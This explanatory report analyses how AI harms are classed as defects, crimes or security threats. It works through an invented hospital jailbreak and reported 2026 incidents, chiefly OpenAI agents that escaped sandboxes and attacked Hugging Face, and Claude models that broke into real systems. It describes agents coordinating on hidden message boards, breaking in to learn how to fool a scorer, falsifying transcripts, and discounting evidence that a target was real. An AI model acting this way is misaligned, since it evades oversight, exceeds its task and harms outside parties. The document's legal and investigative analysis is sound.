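# How AI harms are classified as product defects, crimes or security threats

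## What it means to class an AI harm as a defect, a crime or a security threat

When an AI system injures someone, leaks private data or helps a person break into a computer, whoever responds must choose which body of law to use. Most countries have three that can apply. An injured person can treat the system as a defective product and seek compensation from the company that made it. A prosecutor can treat the episode as a crime. A government can treat the system, or the people using it, as a threat to national security and restrict them by order. The choice determines who investigates, which documents the investigator can demand, how much the public learns, and which safeguards an authority can impose, such as refusals, filters, monitoring or isolation.

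Most of this law is older than the technology, and recent events have strained it. People used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexual deepfakes. Later, in the summer of 2026, the US government placed an export order on two models from the AI company Anthropic, and AI agents from OpenAI (models that pursue a task by taking actions, such as running code) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Each of these events could plausibly fit more than one class.

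### One break-in, three readings

An invented case illustrates the differences. A subscriber to a commercial chatbot asks it to help break into a hospital's network, and it refuses. The subscriber gets around the refusal by claiming to be a security tester working for the hospital. This is a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The chatbot finds a known flaw that the hospital never patched and writes code to exploit it. The subscriber copies patient records and locks the surgical scheduling system. The hospital sends ambulances elsewhere for thirty hours, and one stroke patient reaches treatment too late to recover the use of an arm. The developer had advertised that its chatbot blocks hacking requests. Weeks later, intelligence analysts link the subscriber's payment account, with moderate confidence, to a foreign military.

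The stroke patient's lawyer has little interest in the subscriber and wants to know why merely claiming to be a tester was enough to get past the safeguards, and what a better design would have cost. A prosecutor cares most about the subscriber's state of mind, especially whether the subscriber knew that the hospital had not given permission. A security official is concerned with future attacks and asks whether the foreign military can do the same to fifty hospitals, and whether cutting off its access to the model would help. The official can act without first deciding whether the chatbot was badly designed or the subscriber is guilty.

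### What each class requires

A product case requires a product, a defect, causation and damage. Whether AI counts as a product is contentious. US courts developed this law around physical goods and disagree about whether it covers software. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive includes software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 refers to goods and electricity, so it is unclear whether an online chatbot qualifies.

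The defect in an AI case will usually be a design defect, meaning that the developer's design, rather than an error in making one copy, makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Many US courts require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Product law is known for strict liability, which is responsibility for harm without proof that the defendant was careless or intended it. In design cases, strict liability helps the injured person less than this definition suggests, because arguing that a reasonable alternative existed is close to arguing that the developer was careless.

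Causation is harder to prove when a crime comes between the product and the injury. The patient must show that the harm would not have happened without the defect, and that the connection is close enough to hold the developer responsible. A stranger's deliberate crime can break that connection, unless it is the kind of crime a careful developer should have foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that what counts as causation arguably differs between areas of law, so a finding in one class does not necessarily apply in another. Juries in injury cases may also divide the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) gave mock jurors scenarios with a victim, a user and the company deploying the AI system, and had them judge each party on several blame factors, including whether it clearly contributed to the harm. A jury in the invented case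 would have a fourth party to consider, the hospital that left the flaw open.

Damage generally means bodily injury or harm to property. US courts usually reject product liability claims for lost money alone. The injury to the patient's arm therefore counts, but the hospital would probably need another legal theory to recover its lost revenue.

A crime consists of an act and a mental element, which is the state of mind (intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence) required for that particular offence. The prosecutor must prove both beyond reasonable doubt, which English judges now explain by telling jurors that they must be "sure". The main US federal law against computer hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. 1030, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, so a subscriber who honestly believed that the hospital had agreed would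 have a real defence. The chatbot cannot stand trial, since no criminal court recognises a model as a person. The developer can in principle be tried, because US federal law attributes an employee's crime to the company when the employee was doing the job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. But someone at the company must have had the guilty state of mind, and building a product that a criminal later misuses does not normally establish that state of mind.

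A national security measure requires much less proof than a product defect claim or a prosecution. It rests on a statute that gives the executive discretion, and officials do not have to prove that anybody did wrong. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a US president who declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat can block transactions. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can impose an export control, a rule requiring a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The evidence is often secret, and the 1977 act lets the government show classified material to the judge alone. Congress also exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court, although a company can still argue that an order breaks the Constitution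 or exceeds the statute. American judges have been fairly willing to examine how a president uses emergency powers, but much less willing to examine whether an emergency exists.

### Consumer protection and public nuisance

Two kinds of civil case sit close to product law but belong to public officials, who can bring them without finding an injured buyer.

Consumer-protection law forbids business practices that are unfair, deceptive or unlawful. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer agency, usually enforce it. The FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Deception is simpler to prove. In the hospital case, an attorney general could challenge the developer's false advertisement that the chatbot blocks hacking requests, without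 having to argue about alternative designs.

Public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably endangers or obstructs the public, and a court can order the defendant to stop it. Courts first applied the doctrine to blocked roads and foul water. US states and cities have since used it to sue makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned the state's opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law does not cover the sale of a lawful product. An attorney general who called the release of a chatbot a nuisance would face the same objection. A public nuisance can also fall into more than one class. In England and Wales, causing one has been a statutory crime since 2022, and officials can also sue over it in the civil courts.

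### How the classes compare

The table sets out US law, with European and British differences in the last column.

| | Product defect | Consumer protection and public nuisance | Crime | National security measure | EU and UK contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens the case | The injured person | An attorney general or the FTC; cities and counties in some nuisance cases | A federal or state prosecutor | The president or a department such as Commerce | EU: approved consumer groups can sue for many people at once. UK: the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies without going to court |
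| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt | Whatever finding the statute names, often the official's own judgment | EU: courts presume a defect if the company withholds evidence after a disclosure order. UK: ministers blocking an investment must find a security risk more likely than not |
| Power to compel documents | Discovery, after filing suit | Investigative demands, before filing suit | Grand jury subpoenas and search warrants | Agency subpoenas, licence conditions, intelligence collection | EU: the 2024 directive lets judges order disclosure once a claim looks plausible. UK: police use warrants and production orders |
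| What becomes public | The complaint and any trial; settlements often stay private | The complaint and usually the settlement | The indictment and trial; grand jury evidence stays secret | Sometimes the order, sometimes nothing | UK: judges can hear security evidence in closed session, with a special advocate for the excluded party |
| Remedies | Damages | Civil penalties, refunds, orders to change or stop a practice | Prison, fines, forfeiture | Licence requirements, bans, sanctions | EU: regulators can order a dangerous product off the market without a lawsuit |
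| Who answers for the harm | The developer, and often the seller or operator | The company behind the practice | Usually the user; a company only with proof of the mental element | A foreign state in theory; often the developer or exporter in practice | EU: importers answer for foreign-made products. EU governments keep national security in their own hands |

When someone can demand documents probably matters more for AI than for ladders or lawnmowers, because the developer holds the facts about a chatbot's design and its logs. A federal judge will dismiss a lawsuit that doesn't allege plausible facts, so the patient has to make a credible accusation before seeing those records, while an attorney general can read them before deciding whether to sue.

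Classing an AI harm as a security threat also puts the burden on the developer, whether or not it did anything wrong. The threat comes from a foreign military, but the developer has to apply for the export licence.

The same harm can fall into more than one class. The same thirty hours could lead a prosecutor to charge the subscriber, the patient to sue the developer, an attorney general to sue over the advertisement and the Commerce Department to restrict exports of the model. Failure in one class also doesn't rule out success in another. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but a civil jury, applying a lower standard of proof, found him liable for the same deaths in 1997.

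### Why people fight over the class

People care a great deal about whether an AI harm is classed as a defect, a crime or a security threat, even when several authorities can act at once. Theories from the social sciences help explain why. They all predate modern AI, so the predictions below are drawn from the theories, not from findings about AI incidents.

Deborah Stone, a political scientist, explained such fights as contests between causal stories, in an article of that name in Political Science Quarterly (1989). Stone argued that a misfortune becomes a political problem once people trace it to human action instead of fate. Stone sorted the stories by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result. The story is one of accident if neither is true, intent if both are, and inadvertence if someone guided the action but didn't intend the result. In the fourth kind,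 the mechanical story, someone intended the result but no one guided the action. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* quotes Stone's description of mechanical causes as things with no will of their own that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans" to produce certain consequences. The chapter's example is the false missile alert that Hawaii sent in 2018. Human error triggered the alert, while officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

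Stone expected each side to claim accident, the strongest defence, or intent, the strongest accusation, and to retreat to the positions in between only under pressure. The hospital's developer can therefore be expected to describe an attack by a malicious user and to call its own part an unforeseeable accident. A prosecutor will also allege intent by the subscriber, so the company and the prosecutor may be allies. The patient's lawyer will try to show that the developer's part was inadvertence rather than accident and, if internal emails show that staff knew of the jailbreak, that it came close to intent. A security agency will also allege intent, but will attribute it to someone abroad. The mechanical story fits AI less well than it seems to, because a developer trains a model without choosing each of its consequences.

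It is much less clear that the stories change what happens. Interests and evidence may settle the outcome, with the stories having no effect on it. *The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018) calls narratives "the lifeblood of politics", but it treats a story's influence on policy as a hypothesis, which researchers test by coding the characters, plots and morals in what people say. There is more reason for doubt in court, where server logs can quickly discredit a persuasive story.

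In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drink-driving in the United States, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield used the word "ownership" for a group's power to define a problem for everyone else. He separated causal responsibility (what brought the problem about) from political responsibility (who has to do something about it). For decades Americans blamed road deaths mainly on bad drivers, which made the deaths a matter for police and courts. The design of cars and the lack of any other way home from a bar drew far less attention. After Ralph Nader attacked the carmakers in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars, so the same crash could now be classed as both a driver's crime and a manufacturer's defect.

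The parallel suggests that prosecutors and security agencies will each describe an AI incident in the terms that bring it into their own jurisdiction. Companies should want to deny causing the incident but keep control of the remedy, by publishing their own account and list of fixes before an outside authority does. Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch's well-known 1985 objection to this school of sociology is that its practitioners treat other people's definitions of a problem as social constructions while relying, without acknowledging it, on some facts of their own. In the hospital case, ownership may explain which facts get attention, but it doesn't change the fact that somebody locked the scheduling system, or whether the code came from the chatbot.

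In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how issues come to be classed as security threats, a process they called securitization. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains their theory, someone with authority declares that something with a claim to survival, usually the state, faces an existential threat, to justify emergency measures outside the normal rules. The declaration is a speech act, an utterance that changes the situation, as "I do" does at a wedding. It is only a "securitizing move" until the relevant audience, whether the public or other elites, accepts it. Traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, but only terrorism has brought mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

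On this theory, a security agency will present the threat as urgent and a matter of survival, and will argue that ordinary procedure is too slow. Prosecutors have reason to resist, since emergency measures displace normal procedures such as public trials. Agencies have a practical advantage in such disputes. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which counts US semiconductor export controls as a successful securitization, observes that security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic programmes. The audience then has to judge the threat on evidence the agency selects.

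Companies also use this language themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the responses that AI companies sent to the US government about its AI Action Plan and finds national security arguments throughout. Amazon wrote that economic and security interests are "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". The article objects that equating AI leadership with national security makes the case against regulation nearly irresistible. A developer may well cite security to oppose a product-safety rule, then dispute the threat when an agency restricts one of its own models. The responses are better evidence of how companies lobby in general than of what a company will say just after an incident, when it expects lawsuits.

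The best objection to securitization theory is that it concentrates on what dominant figures say at a single moment, and so can miss bureaucratic practices that build up a sense of threat over time, as McDonald (2008) argues in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*. McDonald adds that the theory is vague about who the audience is and why some warnings persuade it. The focus on statements by dominant figures matters for AI because a licensing officer can add a model to a control list without anyone declaring that the nation's survival is at stake. It is hard to say whether that counts as securitization under the 1998 definition, but it affects the developer either way.

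In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) similarly argue that the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but explains little about what different governments then do with it. They mapped which terms appear near one another in official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. In the EU texts, the terms best connected to other well-connected terms were "conformity assessment" and "notified body", which come from product certification. In the US texts, they were sectors such as education, employment and finance, and "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability". The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability". If these patterns carry over to how governments classify incidents, a European official will treat an AI harm as a product defect more readily than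 an American or Chinese one. This is quite uncertain, because the maps record what governments wrote, not what they enforced, and the US texts include a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

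## Establishing the facts that decide the class

After an AI incident, the damage is usually visible before anyone knows the cause. Investigators need six facts before they can sensibly choose a class. The table shows which class each finding favours.

| Question | Favours a crime | Favours a product defect or unfair business practice | Favours a security measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did any person intend the act? | Yes, or someone knowingly ran the risk | No, or only a stranger who misused the system | Someone hostile did, or could next time |
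| Did a safeguard fail, or did someone leave it out on purpose? | Someone removed it to help a wrongdoer | It failed in normal use, or the company left it out after promising protection | Existing safeguards cannot contain what the model can do |
| Was the system on sale or in testing? | Either | On sale, for a defect; either, for an unfair practice | Either |
| Who suffered the harm? | Any victim the offence covers | An injured person or the owner of damaged property, for a defect; consumers, for an unfair practice | A government, essential services or many targets at once |
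| Was a foreign state involved? | No, or police can reach its agents | No | Yes |
| Who holds the logs? | Someone the police can search | A developer that a judge or attorney general can compel to produce them | An intelligence agency, or a company willing to share with one |

One incident can easily produce answers that point to a product defect, a crime and a security threat. Who holds the logs has no bearing on blame, but the holder largely controls whether anyone else can answer the other five questions.

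### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of what the public knows about the July 2026 break-in comes from Hugging Face, the victim; OpenAI, whose agents did it; researchers whom OpenAI invited in; and California, which is now suing OpenAI. The earliest account is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible and released a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described what the agents had done and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the same day as the technical report. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* followed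 on 16 November.

The incident began while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI intended to seal off the agents' sandboxes from the internet and from one another, but the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal server.

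According to the technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May faced a task it couldn't complete without the internet, and it tried unsuccessfully to get online through that server. By 13 May agents were using the server to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The server crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July, and responders discovered only then how much control the agents had gained. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

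On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw and set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on it, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to send it confidential files, and by that afternoon agents were running their own code inside the company's systems. They eventually copied four private code repositories. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

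When Hugging Face published its notice three days later, it knew that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack but not whose it was. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents inside its own infrastructure. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had left, and the two companies realised they had been investigating the same attackers.

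### Where the accounts differ

California puts the length of the attack at roughly two and a half days. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six. The figures differ mostly because they start counting at different points. California's fits the time from the first theft of files on 11 July to the lockout on 13 July. The longer figures include the escape from the sandbox, and six days is close to the window that Wijk and colleagues examined, 7 to 13 July. The right starting point depends on how the harm is classified. A prosecutor counting unauthorised access would start on 10 or 11 July, whereas a regulator judging OpenAI's oversight would start no later than the alert of 27 June.

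The accounts also differ on who discovered the attack. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had found the activity internally. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. The technical report partly reconciles the two. OpenAI's tool raised the alert of 19 July, but it concerned OpenAI's systems, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days.

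The early account was most wrong about motive. In July OpenAI said the models had broken in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the message board. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents worried that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Because hundreds of agents broke into a company to evade a check that apparently wasn't running, the incident looks much more like a malfunction than a theft.

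### What the answers favour

There is no evidence that any person intended the break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as strongly believing that "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw. Agents joined the attack despite noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task, but the law cannot treat an agent's notes as a guilty mind. The closest sign of a guilty mind in a person is the advice of 27 June to let the run continue. Staff knew at that point that agents were misusing an internal server, but that is far from knowing that the agents would break into another company, and a prosecutor would need evidence of that knowledge.

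Some safeguards failed, and OpenAI had deliberately left others out. It had switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests in its public products to measure the models' full ability. This is standard practice in such tests, and developers would have trouble designing safeguards for a model without measuring its full ability. But with the classifiers off, the test relied entirely on isolation and monitoring, and both failed. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test.

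Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public with its classifiers on. On 21 July OpenAI called the research model "pre-release", but a week later it added that it had never intended to release the model. The correction matters because it is hard to bring a product claim over something that nobody could buy.

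The harm fell mainly on Hugging Face, which lost confidential data and had to rebuild part of its systems. The agents also used a few people's accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts, and nobody has reported a physical injury. The kind of harm involved also counts against classifying the incident as a product defect.

No foreign state was involved, but Hugging Face could not have known that on 16 July. Its record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder was enough to reconstruct what had happened, but not which model had done it or why. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the logs because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI held the agents' reasoning, the staff's messages and the earlier alerts.

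These facts don't fit a crime or a classic defect claim well. They fit better with a claim about how OpenAI ran its business, and California did sue under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

### "Rogue AI", carelessness or a foreseeable attack

OpenAI's first account focused on the models' behavior, saying they were "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal and went to extreme lengths to reach it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, agreed that the system had done the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". If that is the whole explanation, no person is guilty, and the natural response is to prepare for a new kind of threat. In its technical report, OpenAI accordingly warns that hostile groups will deliberately build such collectives of agents. The "rogue"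 account therefore mostly supports classifying the hack as a security threat.

It gives OpenAI less protection against a claim of bad design. A system that disregards its instructions is roughly what an ordinary person would call defective, and there is evidence that training encouraged the behaviour. In some training runs, models received positive rewards after exploiting their environment in ways OpenAI had not intended, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also trained the research model while agents had the improvised message board and a way onto the internet.

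Others saw ordinary human carelessness. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the same newspaper that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards", and that talk of a rogue agent deflects blame from the company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) similarly blamed a lack of reasonable controls and oversight. The benchmark supports this view. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Cools also said that the system simply followed its prompt, which is probably wrong because the instructions ruled out other methods. Carelessness supports a negligence claim and often a design claim. It also supports an unfair-practice claim if the company had told the public that it was careful.

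California goes further and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs of escape, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. It said publicly that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026), and argued that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

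That reply may persuade a judge that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also weakens any argument that the attack was unforeseeable.

OpenAI's own timeline supports California's case. By 5 July the company knew that agents in this same test had taken over the server that connected them to the outside, and it restarted testing two days later. In its favour, it had replaced the server and closed the holes it knew of, the July escape used a new one, and the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the importance of the message board. Even so, another escape attempt was foreseeable. A coordinated attack by hundreds of agents on one particular company was much less foreseeable, but courts generally ask whether a defendant should have foreseen the kind of harm, not its details. By that standard, California seems to have the stronger argument.

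### Anthropic's incidents, and a change of diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. In August the company found a fourth case, from January.

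The outside partner that built the tests for the Claude models had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. Their prompts said the exercise was a simulation without internet access. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with others or to hide evidence. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents coordinated, escaped through an unknown flaw, and tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The falsification was mainly meant to fool the scorer and, it seems, only rarely to fool people.

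The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise, and carried on. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

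In July Anthropic judged this to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed that its surroundings were simulated. On 9 September it retracted much of that judgement. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript, varying the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, in ways that justified carrying on, and that they had been reckless in pursuit of the task. It also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude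 wrote.

The change of diagnosis also changes the class. If the fault was a misconfigured test, the question is which of two companies was careless, and the models are incidental, whereas a fault in the models looks more like a design defect, particularly as customers use some of the same models. A claim by a customer would still be difficult because Anthropic sells the models with additional safeguards, which it says would have blocked the three main incidents. Anthropic also uses "recklessness" to describe a tendency in a model, but in criminal law the word refers to a person who consciously disregards a risk, so a prosecutor could not simply use the finding as proof of criminal recklessness.

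A fifth case weakens the operational explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection does not explain the actions.

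### Naming a foreign state

Attribution is the work of establishing who is behind an incident, and in particular whether a foreign state is. These test incidents required little of it, but it was central to the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic assessed with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. The operators claimed to be testers at a legitimate security firm, much like the subscriber in the invented hospital case. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions.

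Anthropic's evidence came largely from its own service, where it could see the accounts, the instructions and the targets, but it published very little of this. Security researchers complained that they had no network addresses, code samples or other technical traces to compare with their own records, and the public report did not explain how Anthropic had linked the accounts to the Chinese state. Some also wondered why a group that needed secrecy would use a monitored American service when it had Chinese models available. There are plausible answers, such as Claude being better at the work. The missing evidence is a bigger problem, because outsiders must rely on the word of a company with an interest in how the incident is portrayed.

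Attributing the hacking to China mainly changed who took an interest in the case and what they focused on. Within two weeks, the House Homeland Security Committee had invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Anthropic appeared chiefly as the company that had caught a foreign adversary. Without the attribution, the same facts describe unknown customers who lied to get past a commercial product's safeguards, which raises questions about the product. The attribution hardly changed the legal elements, since hacking is a crime whoever pays for it and the quality of a safeguard's design doesn't depend on who got past it. But police can seldom arrest a foreign state's hackers, and foreign states are generally immune from suit in US courts, so security measures become the most practical response.

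Attribution can also decide who pays. In 2017, the NotPetya malware crippled the drugmaker Merck, and the US government blamed Russia's military. In Merck v. ACE, about $1.4 billion in insurance depended on whether the attack was a "hostile or warlike action", which Merck's policies excluded. A New Jersey appeals court held in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply to an attack on a civilian accounting-software company and its customers, whoever was behind it. The parties settled in 2024.

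### Early labels and company-held evidence

Hugging Face had to describe its break-in before it knew who was responsible. Its notice of 16 July referred to an attacker who might have used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one that anyone can download. Both possibilities assumed an outsider with bad intentions, and the company reported a crime, which was reasonable given what it knew. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes a later post in which Delangue wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. The notice did not mention that suspicion.

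Within five days, what had been described as a crime was being described as a testing accident, under a headline in which OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address" a security incident. By late August the supposed motive had changed, and by November a state was calling the incident foreseeable. Early labels do damage when they determine which evidence people look for. An investigator who assumes an outside attack will want the victim's network records, and may ask too late for the evidence needed to investigate a test that went wrong, which includes the agents' transcripts, the instructions and the messages that staff exchanged on 27 June.

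Nearly all of that second set of evidence belongs to the developer. OpenAI was fairly open by the standards of the industry. It gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back when they found gaps in the data. But it chose the dates and agreed the questions. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or how well the company responded, which are the facts that would distinguish an accident from carelessness. OpenAI could also redact the published report, although the investigators state that they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They had six days on the premises and could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away as a precaution.

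The evidence has unusual weaknesses. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, in what appear to have been small trials. There was too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. Anthropic found a similar problem when testing new monitors on its own incidents. One monitor concluded from Mythos 5's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated, and let the attack pass. Investigators should therefore find other supporting evidence before treating an agent's reasoning log as a confession or an alibi.

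California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted correspondence. A company in that position has some legitimate reasons for caution, including trade secrets, flaws that others have yet to fix, and the risk that its answers will be used against it. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report omitted even the exact prompt. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the causes of the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Anthropic's September agreement with METR comes closer to this proposal. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

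## Who must be told of an incident, and how soon

OpenAI chose when to tell the public about the break-in at Hugging Face and which dates outsiders could examine. It could do this largely because the law required so little of it. Each duty to report an incident without being asked covers a particular kind of event, and often a particular kind of company. The table lists the main duties as of December 2026.

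| Duty and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public learn of it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour report | No; anonymised annual report from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
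| New York, RAISE Act: starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No; anonymised annual report from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act: starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as New York | State emergency agency and Attorney General | No; anonymised annual report from 2029 | Same as New York |
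| EU AI Act, Article 73: postponed in effect to December 2027 or later | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Generally no | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55: in force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Generally no | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
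| US, CIRCIA: no duty until a final rule takes effect | Substantial cyber incident at a critical-infrastructure company | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | The cybersecurity agency CISA | No | No fine; a subpoena, then contempt of court |
| US, SEC rule: in force | Material cyber incident at a listed company | Four business days after the company judges it material | Public filing | Yes | SEC enforcement, including civil penalties |
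| EU, GDPR: in force | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority; affected people if the risk is high | Sometimes | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act: reporting since 11 September 2026 | Actively exploited flaw, or severe security incident, in a digital product | 24-hour warning, 72-hour notification, later final report | National response team and the EU agency ENISA | Affected users do | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
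| US, Consumer Product Safety Act: in force | Defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Usually only at a recall | $120,000 per violation; $17.15 million for a related series |
| US, child sexual abuse material: in force | A provider's actual knowledge of apparent material | As soon as reasonably possible | National clearinghouse (NCMEC) | No | $1 million for a large provider's repeat failure |

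### State AI laws

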